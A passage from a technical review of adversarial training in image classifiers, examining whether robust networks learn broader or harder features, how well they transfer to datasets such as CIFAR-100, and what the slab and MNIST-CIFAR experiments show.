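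Because adversarial training removes fragile features, it broadens what a network learns only if the network gains more features than it loses. It might gain some, because losing fragile features causes errors that learning harder features could reduce. But simple features aren't always fragile. The faint checkerboard described earlier is fragile, but the digit in MNIST-CIFAR is hard to erase with a small perturbation. If an attack leaves a simple feature intact, the network has little to gain from learning a harder one. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so any new features did not fully make up for the lost ones.

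The robust features a network learns through adversarial training may also be closely related to the non-robust features they replace. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on fixed-target images, where only non-robust features help, and tested them on images rebuilt from robust networks, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been at or below chance. It was 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%.

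The CIFAR-10 effect is small, and the network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 21.9%, about half of what Ilyas and colleagues obtained with the same kind of dataset. The ImageNet result is clearer and suggests that a robust network can lose a detector for whiskers and gain one for the whole face. The face detector is a different feature, but it doesn't necessarily capture new information about the image.

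### Counting features and dimensions

Recent work has tried to count the features that robust networks represent. Much of it starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. This interference is usually small because few features are present at once, but an attack can combine many small contributions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained toy models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Adversarially trained models represented fewer features per hidden unit than standard ones.

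In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of model to find out which features disappear. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the 70 would be easy to disrupt. When features were rare enough, the standard model represented all 100. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every level of rarity tested.

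The experiment's design makes this result almost inevitable. When each feature appears in 10% of inputs, the attack budget is about 0.9, while the weak features in a typical input have a combined $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.5, so the attack can erase all of them at once. The standard model already represented the 30 strong features, which left adversarial training nothing to add. The experiment therefore shows clearly that adversarial training can remove weak features, but it can't test whether adversarial training replaces them with new ones.

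Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These approximate a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions, and should do so more accurately when the network has fewer features. With the number of directions per input held fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ImageNet ResNet-18s more accurately than those of standard ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the robust networks have less superposition, and say they have no other explanation. But reconstruction could also improve if each image activated fewer features while the total number stayed the same.

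A different measurement seems to contradict this one. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a ResNet-18's 512-entry representation. Principal components are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The count was 12 for a standard network and 143 for a robust one, so they concluded that adversarial training uses more dimensions to learn features.

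This result could also reflect neural collapse. The means of ten fully collapsed classes span only nine dimensions, so the standard network's count of 12 suggests that it had nearly collapsed. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method also collapse, though with more spread within each class. Collapse was much weaker with TRADES, a variant that trains on unaltered images while penalising any difference between the predictions before and after an attack. Ramesh and colleagues used TRADES, so their result may not apply to ordinary adversarial training.

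Weaker collapse could still help transfer, and some of the extra dimensions contain useful information. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a test that kept only the strongest principal components in a robust CIFAR-10 network, then gradually restored the rest. Accuracy on unaltered images rose as components were restored, but accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. The weaker components evidently help with classification but are easier to attack, so even a robust network keeps some fragile features.

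The two measurements can both be right, because a representation can vary in more directions while containing fewer separate features if there is less superposition, meaning that fewer features share each dimension. Neither measurement shows which image properties the network has gained or lost.

### More shape, simpler neurons

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared the features used by standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarial training used an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the standard networks followed shape in 24.56% of the cases where they chose one of the two cues, compared with 67.08% for the adversarially trained networks.

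Burgert and colleagues showed that conflict tests can be misleading, but Chen and colleagues also ran tests that removed one kind of cue at a time. They used only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in percent.

| Test | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues, classified by shape | 22.2 | 70.4 |
| Accuracy with patches shuffled | 58.0 | 34.5 |
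| Accuracy in pure black and white | 17.0 | 53.9 |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 4.0 | 22.3 |

The robust network did worse when shuffling disrupted shape and better when little or no texture remained. Zhang and Zhu (2019) had already reported a shift towards shape in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (2023) examines the effect in more architectures, including transformers, and under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ training.

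Inside the networks, however, Chen and colleagues found three changes towards simplicity:

- **Smoother patterns.** Neighbouring weights in a filter differed less. Total variation, which measures these differences, fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, so this change was not universal.
- **Lower-level features.** The researchers labelled each channel, a group of neurons that applies the same filter across the image, with the human-marked concept that best matched the places where it was active. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors for parts of objects. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors and gained 40 sky detectors.
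- **Fewer kinds of input.** A channel in the robust AlexNet responded to 22.4 different concepts on average, compared with 26.1 in the standard one.

A network can have more texture detectors and still rely less on texture, because shape bias describes the whole network's decisions, while these three measures describe its parts. Later layers can combine simple edges and patches of colour into an outline, so recognising a shape doesn't require a channel that responds to whole objects. Smooth filters may also favour outlines directly. They block rapid changes from pixel to pixel, which make up both adversarial noise and fine texture, but let through the broad contrast between an object and its surroundings.

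The label "texture" is also misleading, because channels with that label contribute to shape decisions too. One AlexNet channel with the texture label "spiralled" responded to car wheels and clocks. Chen and colleagues switched it off and tested the network on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The network changed its answer on 18 images that it had classified by shape and 22 that it had classified by texture. When they repeated this for every channel in the standard AlexNet, channels labelled as texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for texture decisions as for shape decisions. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both. Chen and colleagues call such channels generalists and suggest that they may explain why adversarially trained networks transfer well.

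Training on images with altered textures can produce the same combination. A ResNet-50 trained only on such images relied mostly on shape, yet had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard network. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs reversed both changes. Both this training and adversarial training may have these effects because they make fine texture an unreliable guide to the label.

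Greater reliance on shape doesn't show that a network has overcome simplicity bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. If shape is no harder to learn, a robust network may have exchanged one easy feature for another that is harder to attack. The drop in concepts per channel could mean that the network represents less overall, or that each channel has a more specific role, as one would expect with less superposition.

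### Features shared between networks

Small perturbation budgets may have a different effect from large ones. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon compared the representations of ImageNet networks trained with different budgets. They say that two networks' features overlap when the image patterns that affect one network's features also affect the other's. The features of networks trained with a small budget overlapped substantially with those of every standard network tested, including transformers. No standard network's features overlapped as widely, and the overlap declined again as the budget grew.

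Based on these results, the same researchers propose in *Uncovering Universal Features* that slightly robust networks have "universal features", which tend to overlap with the features of all other networks trained on the same dataset. A standard network seems to depend partly on fragile patterns that other networks don't share. This fits Zhang and Bottou's finding that separately trained networks learn different features.

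A network's features can be more universal without being more numerous. Overlap could arise because a slightly robust network contains many of the features that are otherwise scattered across different standard networks, which would make it broader than any one of them. It could also arise because the network keeps mainly the features that nearly all standard networks share and loses the unusual ones, which would make it narrower but more dependable. The decline in overlap at larger attack budgets is easier to interpret. Springer and colleagues suggest that strongly robust networks begin to ignore many of the non-robust features that standard networks use, so a stronger attack during training could leave a network with less in common with the others.

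## Do the features of robust networks transfer better?

Robust ImageNet networks often transfer better than standard ones, but the advantage is large on some datasets and absent or reversed on others. It also depends on the perturbation budget, the resolution of the target images and the quality of the standard network used for comparison. The few experiments on transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 give conflicting results about which kind of network does better.

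### Twelve target datasets

Salman and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and two versions of the ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each one once in the standard way and once adversarially at each of nine $\ell_2$ budgets, then tested transfer to 12 datasets. For each dataset they compared the best standard network with the best robust one. They picked the architecture, learning rate and budget using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so that the robust networks would not benefit from more chances at a lucky run. The table shows accuracy in percent.

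| Target | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
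| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| Textures | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |

With frozen features, the robust networks beat the standard ones by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. Their lead was under 7 points on every other dataset, and under a quarter of a point on flowers, pets and textures. Fine-tuning reduced most of the differences. The lead on CIFAR-100 fell to 3 points, and the standard networks were slightly ahead on flowers and pets.

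Robust networks were also better starting points for object detection and for instance segmentation, which means outlining each object. The best of several robust ResNet-50s beat one standard ResNet-50 from the same software library. But on COCO, one of the detection benchmarks, a standard ResNet-50 from a different release scored 0.07 points higher than any of the robust networks.

### Source accuracy and robustness

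Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, so the robust networks' lead was surprising. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other stays the same, but adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy.

To test this, they trained six other architectures with a budget of 3. Among these networks, fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with ImageNet accuracy even more closely than it did for standard networks, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 against 0.79. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the most accurate of the six, a DenseNet-161, from 77.4% to 66.1%, but raised its fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 86.5% to 88.7%. On pets, however, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.9%. The least accurate of the six on ImageNet, an MNASNet, gained almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and lost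 nearly 18 points on pets.

### Budget and resolution

The best budget varied widely between datasets. The next table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on a ResNet-50's frozen features, with the network's accuracy on ImageNet in the last row.

| Target | Standard | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 89.31 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 |
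| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 71.29 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 41.58 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 48.73 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 |
| Textures | 68.14 | 66.03 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 90.48 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 |
| ImageNet | 75.80 | 74.14 | 70.43 | 62.83 | 56.13 |

A budget of 3 was best for both CIFAR datasets, but it lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on textures and pets and by more than 11 on birds. Salman and colleagues propose that the best budget depends on how fine the distinguishing features are. They imagine a dataset in which a single pixel determines the label, with a value of 0 for one class and $\delta$ for the other. A standard network can use the pixel however small $\delta$ is, but a network that has learned to ignore changes smaller than $\epsilon$ can't use it if $\delta$ is less than $\epsilon$.

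CIFAR images must be enlarged about eight times in each direction to fit an ImageNet network. One CIFAR pixel then covers a block of about 64 pixels, so changing it by $\delta$ produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of roughly $8\delta$. A network trained with a budget of 3 is therefore insensitive only to changes of up to about 0.4 in the original CIFAR image. For a photograph that was already large, the full budget of 3 applies.

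Salman and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels, scaling them back up and repeating the transfer. The table compares the standard ResNet-50 to the one trained with a budget of 3, again with frozen features.

| Target | Original, standard | Original, robust | Shrunk, standard | Shrunk, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 37.10 | 13.85 | 22.98 |
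| Pets | 90.92 | 82.54 | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 75.42 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Food | 65.49 | 58.90 | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 49.30 | 23.62 | 33.90 |
| Textures | 68.14 | 59.59 | 41.28 | 43.83 |

The robust network did worse on nine of the ten datasets other than CIFAR when the images were at their original size, but better on all ten when they were shrunk. The researchers treat this as support for their explanation rather than proof, because resolution is only a rough measure of how fine the features are.

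The robust network's 21-point lead on CIFAR-100 is poor evidence that it has broader features than the standard network. Each network used the same weights, and so the same features, in both tests, and only the images changed. Shrinking removed fine detail that the standard network needed and that the robust network had learned to do without. A robust network with fewer features could still score higher on blurred images, provided that its features survived the blur. The losses on the original photographs suggest that a budget of 3 removes some useful features.

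Fine-tuning on the shrunk images supports the same conclusion, because the standard network caught up once it could adjust its weights to blurred images. The robust network went from leading by 9 points on Birdsnap to trailing by 0.6, and from leading by 15 points on pets to trailing by 0.5.

Resolution doesn't fully explain the gains, since adversarial training with budgets between 0.25 and 1 raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 4 points on the original aircraft photographs. Training with these budgets may preserve most of the fine detail while changing the features in another useful way. Greater reliance on shape probably doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Networks trained on images with altered textures also rely more on shape, but they transferred worse than robust networks on every dataset in the researchers' comparison.

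### The standard networks in the comparison

Salman and colleagues also report that robust networks improve with width, while standard networks stop improving or get worse. With frozen features on CIFAR-100, the standard ResNet-50 and its two wider versions scored 57.9%, 60.1% and 57.7%. The robust versions of the same three networks, trained with a budget of 3, scored 79.4%, 80.6% and 81.1%.

The drop for the widest standard network looks odd. Training the same architecture with a budget of 0.01 raised its CIFAR-100 score from 57.7% to 72.9%, although its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. In the other three architectures, the same budget changed the CIFAR-100 score by about 2 points at most. Spread evenly over an image, this budget changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Such a small perturbation seems unlikely to have transformed the features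 of only one network, so the widest standard network may have been a poor one for transfer.

This affects the robust networks' overall lead as well as the finding about width, because the widest robust network produced many of the best scores. In the detailed results, leaving out both the standard and robust versions of that network reduces the robust lead with frozen features from 6.8 to 2.7 points on cars and from 2.4 to 0.8 on birds. The lead almost disappears on food, and the standard networks move ahead on scenes. On CIFAR-100, the robust networks still lead by about 20 points.

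Even that lead may be overstated. Shafahi and colleagues also transferred a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 to CIFAR-100, but their standard network scored higher than the robust one, at 72.8% against 68.9%. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 90.5% and 88.3%. They had trained the robust network with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 5/255.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, attribute the disagreement to the norm, because robust networks did better in their own experiments with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. The norm can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and the one with a budget of 4/255 scored 77.2% on CIFAR-100, while its standard counterpart scored 55.6%.

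The standard networks' scores differ more than the robust networks' scores. Shafahi and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 scored about 15 points higher on CIFAR-100 than Salman and colleagues' did. Zhang and Bottou obtained 73.2% from a standard ResNet-50 with frozen features, and Yang, Zhang and Bottou obtained 71.0%, both close to the higher score. Against a baseline of 73%, the best robust ResNet-50 would lead by about 6 points instead of 21.

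That comparison is rough because each group fitted its classifiers differently. Salman and colleagues trained theirs on random crops and let the averages in the network's normalisation layers adapt to the target images. Either choice could affect standard and robust networks differently, and their robust networks might have scored higher with another group's method.

The robust networks also differed. Shafahi and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, and their robust network was 59.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 63.9% for Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. Adding a hidden layer to the classifier on Shafahi and colleagues' network let it fit every CIFAR-100 training image but did not improve test accuracy, so the network probably didn't have many useful features that a linear classifier couldn't use.

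### Small target datasets and partial attacks

Utrera and colleagues compared one standard and three robust ImageNet ResNet-50s on six target datasets. They varied the number of target images and the number of layers they retrained, fine-tuning 14,400 networks in all. When they retrained the last three convolutional blocks, the network trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets. Its lead was largest with few target images, and it also learned faster.

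This is evidence that the advantage isn't limited to linear probes. But the targets include the CIFAR datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which all consist of tiny images. The advantage was largest on SVHN and KMNIST. The researchers also lowered the resolution of Caltech-101 photographs or filtered out their high spatial frequencies, and the robust network did better on both versions. They conclude that robust networks are biased towards low resolution and low frequencies, which fits the results on shrunk images.

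Adversarial training can improve transfer even when only some of the source images are perturbed. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) perturbed only a chosen fraction of the training images, then froze the network and trained a new classifier with one hidden layer on the target data. They transferred a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 from 200 ImageNet classes to Caltech-256 and a flower dataset. Perturbing 30% of the source images gave nearly the same target accuracy as perturbing all of them, as long as the loss gave more weight to the perturbed images.

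On the source dataset, accuracy on unaltered images usually fell as accuracy under attack rose, but on the target datasets the two rose together. Transfer seemed to improve with more adversarial training, but the study didn't compare the robust networks with a standard one. Some of the improvement from perturbing more images may also come from training more evenly on the source dataset. When the attack covered 10 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, each perturbed image counted 18 times as much as an unaltered one, and accuracy on the other 90 classes suffered.

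Losch and colleagues showed that adversarial training changes features that many classes share. When they attacked only the cat images in CIFAR-10 during training, the network was 37.8% accurate on attacked images from the other nine classes, compared with practically 0% for a standard network.

Recent work on robust transfer mostly aims instead to keep the target network resistant to attack without using much compute. For example, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compares fast and slow attacks for fine-tuning networks that are already robust. Such experiments don't need a standard source network, so they can't show whether robust or standard networks have better features.

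### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, give a reason to expect broader features from robust networks. One can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a robust network represents the image almost the same way as a chosen photograph. The result looks much like the photograph, even if the photograph comes from a dataset the network has never seen. This doesn't work with a standard network. A robust representation must therefore retain details that the source labels don't require, and another task might use them.

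Terzi and colleagues compared how well robust and standard ResNet-50s transfer. They trained the robust ones with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, and transferred each network by retraining its last layer and the normalisation layer before it. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the robust network reached 44.9% accuracy and the standard one 35.8%. Shafahi and colleagues had found the reverse with a wide ResNet.

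| Source network | Attack in robust training | Standard (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$, budget 1 | 35.76 | 44.92 |
| Wide ResNet | $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 49.66 | 41.59 |

The $\ell_\infty$ attack allows larger perturbations, even when measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. A moderate attack might improve transfer and a stronger one harm it. But the two robust networks scored within 3.4 points of each other, while the standard ones were 13.9 points apart, so which type transferred better depended more on the choice of standard network than on the choice of robust network.

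Standard networks can easily differ from one another by this much. When Zhang and Bottou removed weight decay from a standard ResNet-18's training, its CIFAR-100 score rose by about 20 points, more than twice the gain from adversarial training in Terzi and colleagues' test. Adversarial training may also work in a similar way to removing weight decay. Robust networks tend to keep more spread within each class than standard networks do, so they may transfer better because they compress each class less, without having learned any harder features.

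Terzi and colleagues argue that robust features are most useful when the target differs greatly from the source. Their robust CIFAR-10 network scored 58.3% on SVHN, against 36.6% for the standard one. The standard network did better when transferring from CIFAR-100 to the less varied CIFAR-10, scoring 80.2% against 74.5%. Shafahi and colleagues also found that the standard network did better on that pair, with 83.1% against 72.1%. When they trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes and transferred to the other half, the standard network scored 71.4% and the robust one 58.5%.

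With ImageNet as the source, Terzi and colleagues used a single budget of 3 without searching for the best one. The standard network did much better on birds (53.6% to 35.9%), dogs (88.4% to 66.3%) and indoor scenes (72.8% to 63.1%). The robust network did better on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two MNIST datasets, but these all have tiny images, so the ImageNet results can't separate the effect of distance from that of resolution. The SVHN result with a CIFAR-10 source is more informative because both datasets have images of the same size. Even so, digits consist of broad strokes with little texture, which suits a network that responds to large, smooth patterns.

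A network can retain more of the image in its representation and still favour simple features when classifying it. When Terzi and colleagues reconstructed what a robust CIFAR-10 network effectively uses, they noticed that green was strongly associated with the frog class. An attack limited to small pixel changes can't turn a green image brown, so adversarial training does little to reduce the network's reliance on that colour.

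Fine-tuning gives mixed results too. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one robust network did marginally better than the standard one and the other robust baselines did worse. Their ranking roughly followed their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that this accuracy mattered. On SVHN, every robust network did clearly better than the standard one.

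*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) describes a transfer test built from CIFAR-100's superclasses. A robust ResNet-18 named the correct superclass for 87.9% of the source images and 82.5% of the target images, while a standard network's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8%. The robust network was less than 2 points better on the target, and much of the difference between the two drops comes from the standard network's higher accuracy on the source. After fine-tuning, the two networks were almost equally accurate.

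A poorly fitted classifier can make a network's features look much less useful than they are. In *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis, Wünsch (2026) transferred a robust wide ResNet from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 by retraining its last layer, and reached only 10.5% accuracy. Retraining the same layer on perturbed images gave 45.3% on unaltered test images. Training on perturbed images normally lowers accuracy on unaltered ones, and the frozen features were the same, so the first classifier must have failed to use most of the information in them. The thesis includes no standard source network for comparison.

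### An experiment that would settle the question

Existing tests do not show whether a robust CIFAR-10 network has more features than a standard one, different features, or the same features in a less compressed form. A better experiment would need many small networks trained in closely matched ways. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so none would need enlarging.

1. Train ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For each budget, also train networks on random perturbations of the same size. Use the same crops, flips and training length throughout, and train five networks per setting both with and without weight decay. This makes 170 networks.
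2. Save copies during training, and train extra standard networks on fewer images. These provide standard networks with source accuracies as low as those of the most robust ones. Plotting CIFAR-100 accuracy against CIFAR-10 accuracy then shows whether robust networks do better than standard networks of equal source accuracy.
3. Fit a linear probe at every layer, including the layers of untrained networks. Rescale the features, and use 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 training images to choose the layer, learning rate and length of training separately for each network.
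4. Report accuracy separately for the 55 animal and vehicle classes and the other 45. Repeat the test with blurred CIFAR-100 images and with ten labelled images per class.
5. Join the representations of a robust and a standard network, of two robust networks and of two standard networks, and fit a probe to each pair.

Comparing joined pairs of networks would show whether a gain comes from having more features or from having different ones. Suppose a robust network scores 50% and two robust networks joined together score 53%. If joining the robust network to a standard one also gives 53%, the standard network contributes little that the robust one lacks. If it gives 58%, adversarial training has left out useful features. Comparing pairs with pairs keeps the number of features equal.

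| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Robust networks lead at the last layer, but not when each network uses its best layer | Adversarial training reduces compression in the later layers |
| Random perturbations improve transfer as much as adversarial ones | The network benefits from more varied training images |
| Robust networks lead only on blurred images | Their features suit images without fine detail |
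| Robust networks lead at their best layer, but joining a standard network adds much more than joining a second robust one | The features are different and not simply more numerous |
| Robust networks lead at their best layer on both groups of classes, at equal source accuracy, and a standard network adds no more than a second robust one | Adversarial training has broadened the features |
| Robust networks trail at every layer and budget, even at equal source accuracy | Adversarial training has narrowed the features |

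The answer could depend on the budget. If robust networks transferred better at small budgets but worse at large ones, that would explain much of the disagreement between Terzi and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues, and would fit the pattern on full-size aircraft photographs. If the robust networks' lead disappeared when both kinds of network were trained without weight decay, reduced compression would be the better explanation. Broader features still wouldn't necessarily be harder ones, because CIFAR-100's labels don't identify which property of an image a network used.

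## Does adversarial training make networks use harder features?

Shuffling the features of a constructed dataset can show whether a robust network uses harder features, whereas transfer to CIFAR-100 can't. Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training this way on slabs and MNIST-CIFAR images, and report that the networks still ignored the harder features. But adversarial training had little chance of succeeding in either test.

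### Slabs with different margins

The slab dataset has 20 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Ten are 5-slabs, with narrow gaps between the positive and negative regions, and ten are 7-slabs, with wider gaps. The 5-slabs are simpler, but a small perturbation can more easily move an example across their gaps. The 7-slabs are harder to learn but more robust, so a network should benefit from learning them when its inputs are adversarially perturbed.

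A boundary that uses only the ten 5-slabs can be at most 0.30 from the nearest example in $\ell_2$ distance. A boundary that uses all 20 coordinates can reach 0.62. Squared distances in separate coordinates add up, so the ten 7-slabs alone allow at most about 0.54. A network therefore has to use 7-slabs to withstand, for example, every perturbation of size 0.40.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 6,000 examples, using a 40-step attack. Ordinary training could learn the 7-slabs from that many examples.

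| Units per layer | Trained successfully | Stayed at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Budgets up to 0.1 | Budgets of 0.2 and above |
| 1,000 | Budgets up to 0.25 | Budgets of 0.30 and above |

Successful networks classified every example correctly, even under attack. Shuffling the 5-slabs reduced their accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the 7-slabs had no effect. Increasing the width to 2,000 units did not help.

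Adversarial training made these networks use more features, but the extra features were no harder than the first. A single 5-slab is enough to classify every unperturbed example, but a boundary that withstands perturbations within a budget of 0.25 has to combine several 5-slabs, or about seven if they contribute equally.

The failures at 0.30 and above are harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues attribute them to problems with optimisation, and Mądry and colleagues had also seen small networks collapse to a constant prediction under strong attacks. The narrower network failed at a budget of 0.2, where the 5-slabs would have been enough, so training can fail even when a network doesn't need harder features. We can't tell from the experiment whether the wider network failed because it couldn't find the 7-slabs or because the attack was too strong for it to learn anything.

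Starting adversarial training from a network that already used the 7-slabs, or raising the perturbation budget gradually during training, would help to separate these explanations. If a network then reached high accuracy at a budget of 0.40, the original failure would have occurred because training did not find a solution that existed, and adversarial training could at least preserve harder features that a network had already learned.

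### MNIST-CIFAR under a large attack

The second test used the images that combine a digit with a photograph of an automobile or truck. Shah and colleagues trained three convolutional networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.30. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at about 99.9% or higher. The table gives accuracy in percent under attack and after shuffling one half of the image.

| Network | Under attack, standard | Under attack, robust | After shuffling, standard | After shuffling, robust |
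|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 49.4 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

The paper labels the shuffling results "CIFAR10-randomized" and takes them as evidence that the robust networks ignored the photographs. By the paper's own definition, the results would instead mean that the networks depended on the photographs.

The label is probably wrong. The standard networks also score about 50% in these columns, although the paper's main experiments show that they rely on the digits, not the photographs. The columns most likely give accuracy after shuffling the digits, which would fit the paper's conclusion.

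Even with the label corrected, the evidence is weaker for robust networks than for standard ones. An accuracy of 50% doesn't rule out a slight dependence on the photographs, and the researchers report the AUC and the distribution of scores only for the standard networks.

### Could the photographs have helped?

Another problem with the MNIST-CIFAR test is that the simple feature was also more robust to attack. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack budget of 0.30 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. It allows an attack to make any two pixel values equal if they differ by no more than 0.6. Much of the contrast in a photograph is smaller than that, so the attack could turn large parts of an automobile or truck a uniform grey. A digit's white strokes would still differ from the black background by at least 0.4.

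A smaller budget wouldn't have made the test fairer, because no $\ell_\infty$ budget makes the photograph necessary while leaving it intact. At 8/255, both the photograph and the digit would remain recognizable, and the network could keep its loss low using the digit alone. Erasing the digit completely takes a budget of 0.5, which is also enough to turn every photograph uniform grey.

A better test would use faint digits. If the stroke and background differed by only 0.05, a budget of 8/255 could erase the digit but leave most of the photograph recognisable. A network would then have to use the photograph to resist the attack. In the slab dataset, budgets between 0.30 and 0.62 can already erase the easier feature but not the harder one, but training failed at all budgets in that range.

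Some simple features are fragile in practice. In the slides *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2023), Netrapalli, one of Shah's co-authors, compares two models trained on coloured digits, one relying on colour and the other on shape. Both were 99% accurate, but with a perturbation of 0.1, accuracy fell to 53% for the colour model and 85% for the shape model. Adversarial training on such images would therefore reward reliance on shape. Netrapalli nevertheless writes that adversarial training doesn't fix simplicity bias, referring to the earlier experiments.

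### More reliance on backgrounds

If a network needs more features to resist an attack, it may add spurious ones. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse this possibility for linear regression. In their model, the core features determine the output $y$, and the spurious features only correlate with the core ones. Ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight. Under an attack with budget $\epsilon$, the worst loss for an example $x$ becomes

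$$\big(|y - \theta\cdot x| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the weights $\theta$, and the attack's norm determines the norm used in the penalty. $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean length of the weights for an $\ell_2$ attack and the sum of their absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

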